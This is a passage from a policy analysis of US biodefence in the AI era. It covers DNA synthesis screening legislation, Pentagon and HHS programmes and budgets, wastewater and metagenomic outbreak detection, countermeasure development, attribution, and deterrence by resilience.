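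The last requirements of the new federal policy take effect on 11 October 2027. Two days later, California will start enforcing the parts of the old framework that were originally due in October 2026, including its definition of dangerous sequences by function. California suppliers could reasonably use NIST's new list to interpret that definition, but the state law doesn't guarantee that this would be enough to comply.

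### Conflicting and ageing rules

The letter's signatories hoped states would avoid a patchwork of rules by copying existing federal guidelines. California did so but may still end up with different rules, because the guidelines changed. If other states choose different versions, a supplier that ships nationally could have to satisfy several definitions of the same danger. Gammack supported California's effort but warned that customers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

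S. 3741 could still leave suppliers subject to both federal and California rules. Its regulations would replace earlier voluntary federal guidelines, but the bill has no clause overriding state law, so California could keep requiring its own attestation unless a court found that the two sets of rules conflicted. For now the burden is modest, because a supplier whose screening satisfies the new federal policy probably already meets most of California's requirements.

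A federal law could also go out of date. S. 3741 deals reasonably well with newly discovered pathogens and toxins, because Commerce could use a fast procedure to add sequences to its list provisionally before the two-year review. A list is less useful against a protein that an AI model has redesigned to look unfamiliar. The bill would require NIST to develop prototype models for predicting function, but would not require suppliers to use them. Gammack therefore treats compulsory participation and better technology as separate problems. A mandate would mainly solve the first, though ARI argues that it would also create demand for better tools.

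### Whether large suppliers would shape the rules

Hopkins lists regulatory capture as one of the main challenges for screening policy. ARI finds this worry "largely unpersuasive" because the market is competitive and fragmented, cheap tools exist, and regulators can adapt the rules to different kinds of business.

A fragmented market makes it harder for one company to dominate the process, but it also includes small firms to protect. Even a firm that receives few orders needs someone who knows enough to judge a flagged one. S. 3741 would help by offering technical assistance with ambiguous results and exempting clearly harmless products from customer checks. These measures seem adequate for ordinary screening, but the cost of audits will depend on regulations that do not yet exist.

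Beal and Alexanian want industry to lead in writing standards, partly because no government had managed in two decades to build and maintain a database of dangerous sequences. The November policy now gives NIST much of that task. Beal and Alexanian also fear that officials focused on security would flag too many sequences and obstruct legitimate research. The opposite danger, that industry would keep the rules too weak, may be more serious.

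The evidence suggests that experts can agree on the risk of most sequences. When the International Gene Synthesis Consortium analysed test sequences, experts agreed on the risk of about 76 per cent and disputed only 5 per cent. Scientists had studied the remaining 19 per cent or so too little to classify them confidently. An industry-led group has used this approach to publish standards for viruses with pandemic potential and for regulated toxins. Regulators could therefore enforce rules on the clear cases while research continues on the others.

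Every flag costs a supplier money, which gives the industry a reason to leave doubtful sequences unflagged. Under S. 3741, Commerce would consult companies and scientists, but Commerce itself would decide what goes on the list. That seems sensible, provided that officials have enough expertise to reject the industry's advice when it is wrong.

### Suppliers abroad

S. 3741 would apply to a foreign supplier that sells to people in the United States, but penalties would be difficult to collect from a company with no American office or assets. The bill would not apply when a buyer abroad orders from a foreign supplier. Beal and Alexanian warn that very strict standards could encourage "provider shopping", in which customers take their orders to countries with looser rules. A pathogen made in one of those countries could still reach the United States.

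Hopkins is more optimistic about the effect of American rules. She argues that the US could spread screening abroad without a treaty by requiring it of foreign suppliers that want American customers. Once a company had bought the software and trained its staff, screening its other customers would cost relatively little. She also recommends aligning American rules with international standards, so that suppliers could use one system in several countries.

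The argument is plausible, but companies could behave differently. A supplier might screen only its American orders to avoid delaying the others. The effect would be stronger if other large markets adopted similar rules. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, and the British government has said it will consider making screening compulsory. Access to the US market gives Washington little influence over a supplier that neither has nor wants American customers.

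## Defence agencies, detection and medical countermeasures

If someone obtains unscreened DNA and releases a pathogen, the remaining defences are to detect the outbreak, treat people and find out who was responsible. Three federal departments share most of this work. HHS, the health department, protects the civilian population, the Department of Homeland Security watches for attacks and guards the borders, and the Defense Department keeps its forces able to fight. (Since September 2025, the Trump administration has also called the Defense Department the Department of War.)

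The work of the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) overlaps because soldiers and civilians catch the same diseases. ASPR, the HHS preparedness agency, leads the development, purchase and stockpiling of medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) describes how its research authority, BARDA, works with public and private partners on these products. The Defense Department runs a separate programme for its troops.

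The overlap is greatest in disease monitoring. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list eight agencies or groups of agencies that collect biological data, none of which has the authority to combine it all. A Homeland Security centre has had the job of coordinating them since 2007, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues judge it ineffective because it cannot make other agencies share their data.

The National Biodefense Strategy is meant to coordinate this system. The Biden administration published the current version in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. One of its goals is to be able to assess a biological threat within a week of getting a suitable sample. As of early December 2026, the Trump administration does not appear to have replaced it. In September, the Atlantic Council was still urging the president to update the national strategies.

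### What the Pentagon plans to do

In its *Biodefense Posture Review* of August 2023, the Defense Department promised earlier warning of threats, better-prepared forces, faster responses and closer coordination among its programmes. It also created a Biodefense Council to oversee the changes.

Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence and for chemical and biological defence, began a campaign for "biodeterrence" in March 2026. The policy aims to stop an attack from achieving its purpose and to threaten attackers with punishment. Tune (2026) reported in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* that the campaign includes using AI for attribution and updating the 2023 review.

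Kadlec was speaking at the launch of the National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), a study sponsored by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The agency counters weapons of mass destruction and manages much of the Pentagon's early research on chemical and biological defence.

In September 2026, the Army updated its 2021 biodefence strategy. It wants to be ready to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035, according to *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (Tucker, 2026). One officer involved said the hard part would be collecting and analysing samples during a crisis or war.

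In *USANCA’s Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*, a sceptical commentary on the strategy, Mauroni (2026) doubts that Army leaders will consider biological threats worth much time or money. But the Army's concern has some basis, since COVID-19 infected more than 1,000 sailors on the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* in 2020 and kept the ship in Guam for weeks.

The Pentagon pays for much of its biodefence research through the Chemical and Biological Defense Program. HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program*, part of a website that summarises federal budget documents, gives these requests for fiscal year 2026:

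| Type of work | Request |
|---|---|
| Basic research, including AI for the early stages of drug discovery | $36.6 million |
| Advanced technology, including AI for predicting exposure, monitoring disease and developing tests | $247.0 million |
| Prototypes | $272.9 million |
| Upgrades to systems already in use | $79.1 million |
| Research management | $67.3 million |

These lines add up to about $703 million. They leave out applied research, the final stage of development and buying finished equipment. They also cover chemical weapons, so the biological share is smaller, and they do not show how much goes to AI. The request for basic research is more than a quarter below the roughly $51 million that HigherGov gives for 2014, even before adjusting for inflation.

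The department requested $343.7 billion for all research, development and testing in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Doubling the five lines in the table would bring them to only about 0.4 per cent of that. Biodefence is a small part of the Pentagon's work, but the share alone doesn't prove neglect, because vaccines cost far less to develop than aircraft.

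### Defence bills and the biotechnology commission

Congress's annual defence authorization act sets policy for the department and approves its programmes. The act for fiscal 2026 supports some of the work on attribution, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. It also includes a version of the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal dealings with certain foreign biotechnology companies. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the 2027 budget request, Congress had passed neither the authorization act nor the defence appropriations act for that year.

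Much of the pressure for biotechnology clauses in these acts comes from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it. In April 2025, the commission recommended that the government spend at least $15 billion on biotechnology over five years and set up a White House office to coordinate the work. It was mainly worried that China would overtake the United States.

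In September 2026, the commission announced two bipartisan bills, described in Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Members introduced both in the House and the Senate:

- The Protecting Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10569 and S. 5502) would give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to develop and carry out a plan for protecting the industry under the existing rules for critical infrastructure. The department would later have to report any important areas that remained unprotected.
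- The Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10568 and S. 5522) would put the department's cybersecurity agency in charge of securing systems that hold genetic sequences and other sensitive biometric data.

The bills would protect companies and databases from hackers and saboteurs. This could help indirectly against biological attacks, for instance by keeping vaccine factories running, but neither bill would fund tests or vaccines. Both bills will also lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to go further and make biotechnology its own critical infrastructure sector, overseen jointly by the homeland security, defence and health departments.

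### Detecting an outbreak

The best-known American system for detecting a biological attack is BioWatch, which the Department of Homeland Security has run with local authorities since 2003. It has about 600 air collectors, mostly outdoors, in more than 30 jurisdictions. Laboratories test the samples for the genetic signatures of specific agents. A decision about whether there is a threat to public health can come 12 to 36 hours after a collector captures an agent.

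BioWatch could give useful warning if someone sprayed a familiar agent near a collector, but it can miss a new agent or a familiar one altered enough to evade the test. It played no role in detecting COVID-19, which spread from person to person in places the system did not monitor.

Health officials also look for unusual numbers of patients with similar symptoms. This method can find an unfamiliar disease, but only after many people have become ill. The disease may also be mistaken for a common one. The first American cases of COVID-19 came during flu season, when few doctors tested patients to confirm flu.

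Sewage monitoring has produced better results. Infected people shed traces of the virus whether or not they see a doctor, and studies found the COVID-19 virus in wastewater four to seven days before cases rose. If infections double every three days early in an outbreak, an official with six days' extra warning can act when only a quarter as many people are infected.

The federal government invested about $500 million in the National Wastewater Surveillance System between 2021 and 2024. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues give its coverage as 42 per cent of the population in one passage and 47 per cent in another. Like BioWatch, the system relies mainly on tests for known pathogens.

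In metagenomic sequencing, a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for particular organisms. Sewage contains too much human, bacterial and viral material for people to sort through by hand, but AI could learn what is normal for each place and flag anything unusual, including sequences that look engineered. SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory is developing this approach, but the government has not adopted or funded it nationally.

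False alarms would be a problem. If 1,000 sites each sent in one sample a day and the software wrongly flagged one sample in a thousand, officials would face about one false alarm a day, while a real attack might never come. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that a person review each alert before the government takes serious action. Officials also need to agree beforehand on how to respond to an alert, as Panjabi's team did for bird flu, since extra testing in one city is much easier to justify than closing its schools.

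Sequencing all the genetic material in a sewage sample also captures human DNA. The privacy risk to any one person is small when the sample comes from a large city, but greater when it comes from a single prison or military base. The Belfer team proposes that laboratories remove human sequences from the data, and that Congress bar its use for ordinary law enforcement, immigration enforcement and insurance decisions unless a law specifically allows it.

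Early detection achieves little if doctors cannot test patients. The United States and South Korea both found their first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. South Korea could quickly authorise tests from private laboratories because it had prepared the rules in advance. American laboratories could also make accurate tests, but at first they needed emergency authorisation to use them on patients, and the CDC's own test was faulty. Better AI would not have fixed these failures of regulation and manufacturing.

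The United States has since cut its disease monitoring. In 2025, HHS withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health programmes, including $8.9 billion in grants for tracking infectious disease and running laboratories. Health departments reported losing outbreak staff and the specialists who exchange laboratory data. A court ordered HHS to restore the money to 23 states and the District of Columbia while their lawsuit continues, but the order does not cover the other states.

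Much of the lost money dated from the pandemic, and the government was never going to keep spending at that rate. But Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that this cycle of emergency spending and cuts makes continuous monitoring nearly impossible. They recommend a trust fund with contracts of five to ten years, and metagenomic sequencing at every federally supported wastewater site within five years. Both would be sensible, since unusual results can only be identified by comparison with a record of normal ones.

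### Inspecting what crosses the border

Customs and Border Protection might be able to intercept a dangerous sample before it causes an outbreak. Its agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard protocol for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. The article attributes past interceptions more to luck than to deliberate screening.

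AI-designed material would make this harder, because an unlabelled tube of engineered DNA can look like the tubes laboratories send each other every day. An inspector could use a portable sequencer with software that recognises pathogens, but would still need a reason to open that package.

Better inspection would therefore be most effective against careless researchers and poorly prepared smugglers. Homeland Security Newswire has reported concerns about legitimate scientists who evade shipping rules to save time. These scientists would probably comply if the procedures were clear and they had a reasonable chance of getting caught. Licensed laboratories also make mistakes. The Defense Department, for example, shipped live anthrax bacteria to laboratories in several states and abroad for years.

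### Developing vaccines and treatments

Medical countermeasures reduce the harm from an attack even if nobody predicted it. The federal stockpile includes vaccines and drugs against familiar threats such as anthrax and smallpox. For a new pathogen, the government depends on methods that scientists can adapt quickly. The most successful is mRNA vaccine technology, which lets manufacturers change the genetic instructions but keep most of the production process. This helped them produce COVID-19 vaccines faster than any earlier vaccines.

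DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, tried to do the same for antibody treatments. Its Pandemic Prevention Platform aimed to produce a treatment within 60 days of identifying a new pathogen. In 2020, a company in the programme, AbCellera, found a useful antibody in the blood of a recovered COVID-19 patient, and Eli Lilly began testing it in people about three months later. American regulators authorised it for use on its own that November but withdrew the authorisation the following April because new variants were resistant to it.

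AI may help with this resistance problem. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working on a Pentagon-supported programme called GUIDE, used AI and supercomputer simulations to redesign an antibody that had lost much of its strength against the Omicron variant. They reported in 2024 that the best of the 376 designs they chose for testing worked against Omicron in the laboratory and protected animals. This is good evidence that AI can repair an existing treatment quickly, but weaker evidence that it can produce a treatment for a new disease, because the team began with an antibody that doctors had already given to patients.

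After researchers find a promising molecule, they still have to show that it is safe and effective in people, and a company has to make enough of it. If AI cut the design stage from two months to two weeks but trials and manufacturing still took ten months, patients would get the drug after about ten and a half months instead of twelve.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore recommend preparing the slow stages in advance. Major hospitals would keep staff and contracts ready for clinical trials, and a new federal authority would run trials during an emergency. Companies would commit laboratories, computers and factories to a national reserve. They model this reserve on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines agree to provide aircraft to the military in a crisis.

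The Pentagon has made some smaller arrangements of this kind. In July 2026, Texas Biomed (2026), a research institute with high-security laboratories and a primate centre, announced an agreement to help the Pentagon develop and test countermeasures. The announcement describes a framework for future projects and reports no results.

On the civilian side, by contrast, ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposes $3.3 billion, which is $355 million, or about 10 per cent, less than Congress provided for 2026. In August 2025, HHS announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying that these vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. But speed matters most in the first months of an outbreak, when no vaccine exists, so withdrawing from the fastest proven way to make one looks like a serious loss.

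NIH may pay the Defense Department to develop countermeasures against pandemic influenza, emerging diseases and weapons, under an agreement that had become public by early September 2026. Mauroni cites press reports that the two sides first discussed $1.9 billion and then reduced the amount to $700 million. The lower figure is about equal to the total for the five research lines in the table above.

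Mauroni objects that the Pentagon and HHS already had an agreement to work together on countermeasures, and that Congress had given the money to HHS. He also asks why neither department announced the deal. These are fair points, but his suggestion that the administration wants to weaken NIH is a guess. The Pentagon could manage the projects well, but its first duty is to its troops, and a vaccine for healthy young adults is not necessarily suitable for children or people in their eighties.

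### Finding out who did it

Attribution can take many years. Outside investigators needed nearly two decades to establish that a Soviet weapons plant had accidentally released anthrax in 1979. The FBI took about seven years to name Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence scientist, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed.

Investigators need early samples, a record of how the disease spread, and reference material to compare with the samples. AI is most useful for this comparison. Laboratories' habits, such as favouring certain pieces of DNA or certain ways of joining them, leave patterns in the sequences they engineer. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency for the intelligence services, ran a programme called FELIX that developed tools to detect these patterns.

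In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system identified the laboratory that had made an engineered plasmid, a small loop of DNA, in 81.9 per cent of cases. The system had learned from sequences that those laboratories had shared publicly, but laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens rarely share theirs, and a secret weapons programme would share none. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that a useful system for high-security laboratories would need 10 to 100 times as much data.

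An accuracy of 82 per cent would also be much too low to justify accusing a country of an attack. Even a correct match would show only whose methods resembled those used in the sample. Someone could have stolen the material or deliberately copied another laboratory's methods. Investigators would need other evidence, such as the DNA order records that suppliers must keep under the November policy, intercepted messages or a witness.

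AI could also help attackers disguise their work, since a model that recognises a laboratory's habits could in principle help someone remove them. It is also unclear how well current methods would work on an agent designed entirely by AI. The company Radical Numerics claims its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Recognising that a pathogen is engineered would help by ruling out a natural outbreak, but it would not identify the culprit.

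The Belfer team wants Congress to turn FELIX from a research project into a permanent service, with a library of signatures from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The library would need strong protection, since a forger could use it to learn which signatures to imitate.

Other obstacles are mostly organisational and diplomatic. The FBI wants to preserve samples as evidence, while health officials want to distribute them so that scientists can develop tests and treatments. The government has a protocol for settling such conflicts, but no single official is in charge of it, and the White House has lost many of the people who made it work. The United States has also left the World Health Organization and withdrawn health staff from other countries, which makes it harder to get early samples from abroad. The United Nations has a procedure for investigating alleged biological attacks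 but has never used it for that purpose.

### Known agents and unknown ones

No public budget appears to separate defence against known agents from defence against new ones. The Chemical and Biological Defense Program groups most of its work by purpose, such as understanding threats or protecting troops, and many products, such as masks, work against both known and new agents.

The government's existing systems mostly target known agents. BioWatch tests for a fixed list, the $500 million wastewater system mostly does the same, and much of the stockpile is for particular diseases. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that the country lacks a national capability to detect signatures that match no known pathogen.

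This balance is defensible because anthrax has killed people in real attacks, while an AI-designed pandemic virus remains hypothetical, and an attacker with limited skills would probably choose a familiar agent. But AI could help someone alter a familiar agent to evade a test or vaccine. Spending more on methods that work against both familiar and engineered agents, such as metagenomic sequencing, adaptable vaccines and protective equipment, would avoid having to guess which threat is more likely.

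### Can resilience deter an attack?

*Deterrence by Resilience*, the Belfer team's August 2026 report, mainly argues that strong defences can prevent attacks as well as limit the damage. Governments usually deter an enemy by making an attack hard to carry out or by threatening to retaliate. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think both are unreliable in biology, because the materials are widely available and the attacker may stay hidden. But if a country can detect an outbreak early, treat people and recover quickly, an attacker has less to gain, which could discourage even one who expects never to be identified.

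The report's definition of traditional deterrence already includes stopping an enemy from achieving its objectives, which is much of what resilience does, so the idea is less new than it sounds. The report's main contribution is to treat hospitals, vaccine factories and sewage monitoring as part of national security, which could help them compete for funding.

The argument is most convincing for a state that wants a military advantage. If a government considering using a virus to delay an American deployment expects the Pentagon to detect it within days and protect most American troops, it would be risking war and the infection of its own people for only a short delay. This deterrent depends on the state believing that the defences work, however, and foreign governments may doubt that when they read about the cuts to American health agencies.

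Resilience would do less to deter a state that mainly wants to cause disruption without taking the blame. Such a state might infect livestock, because a few cases can be enough to close export markets. A quick recovery would reduce the damage, but even a small outbreak could achieve the state's aim. Attribution probably matters more in this case, because the attacker is relying on secrecy.

Groups that want mass death are even harder to deter. After Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed, the cult turned to the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If such a group expects a biological attack to fail, it may switch to another weapon or target a country with weaker defences. A contagious virus released there could still reach the United States.

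A lone attacker with a limited goal may not care about national resilience. The anthrax letters caused widespread fear, and the country's ability to recover from a pandemic would not have reduced it. An insider like Ivins would also have known better than most people what the defences could and could not do.

Nobody can count the attacks that resilience prevents, so its effect on deterrence will remain largely a matter of judgement. But much of the case for the spending does not depend on deterrence, because sewage monitoring, hospital trials and vaccine factories would also save lives in a natural pandemic or after a laboratory accident. Officials can measure how many days of warning they get and how quickly a new vaccine reaches patients.
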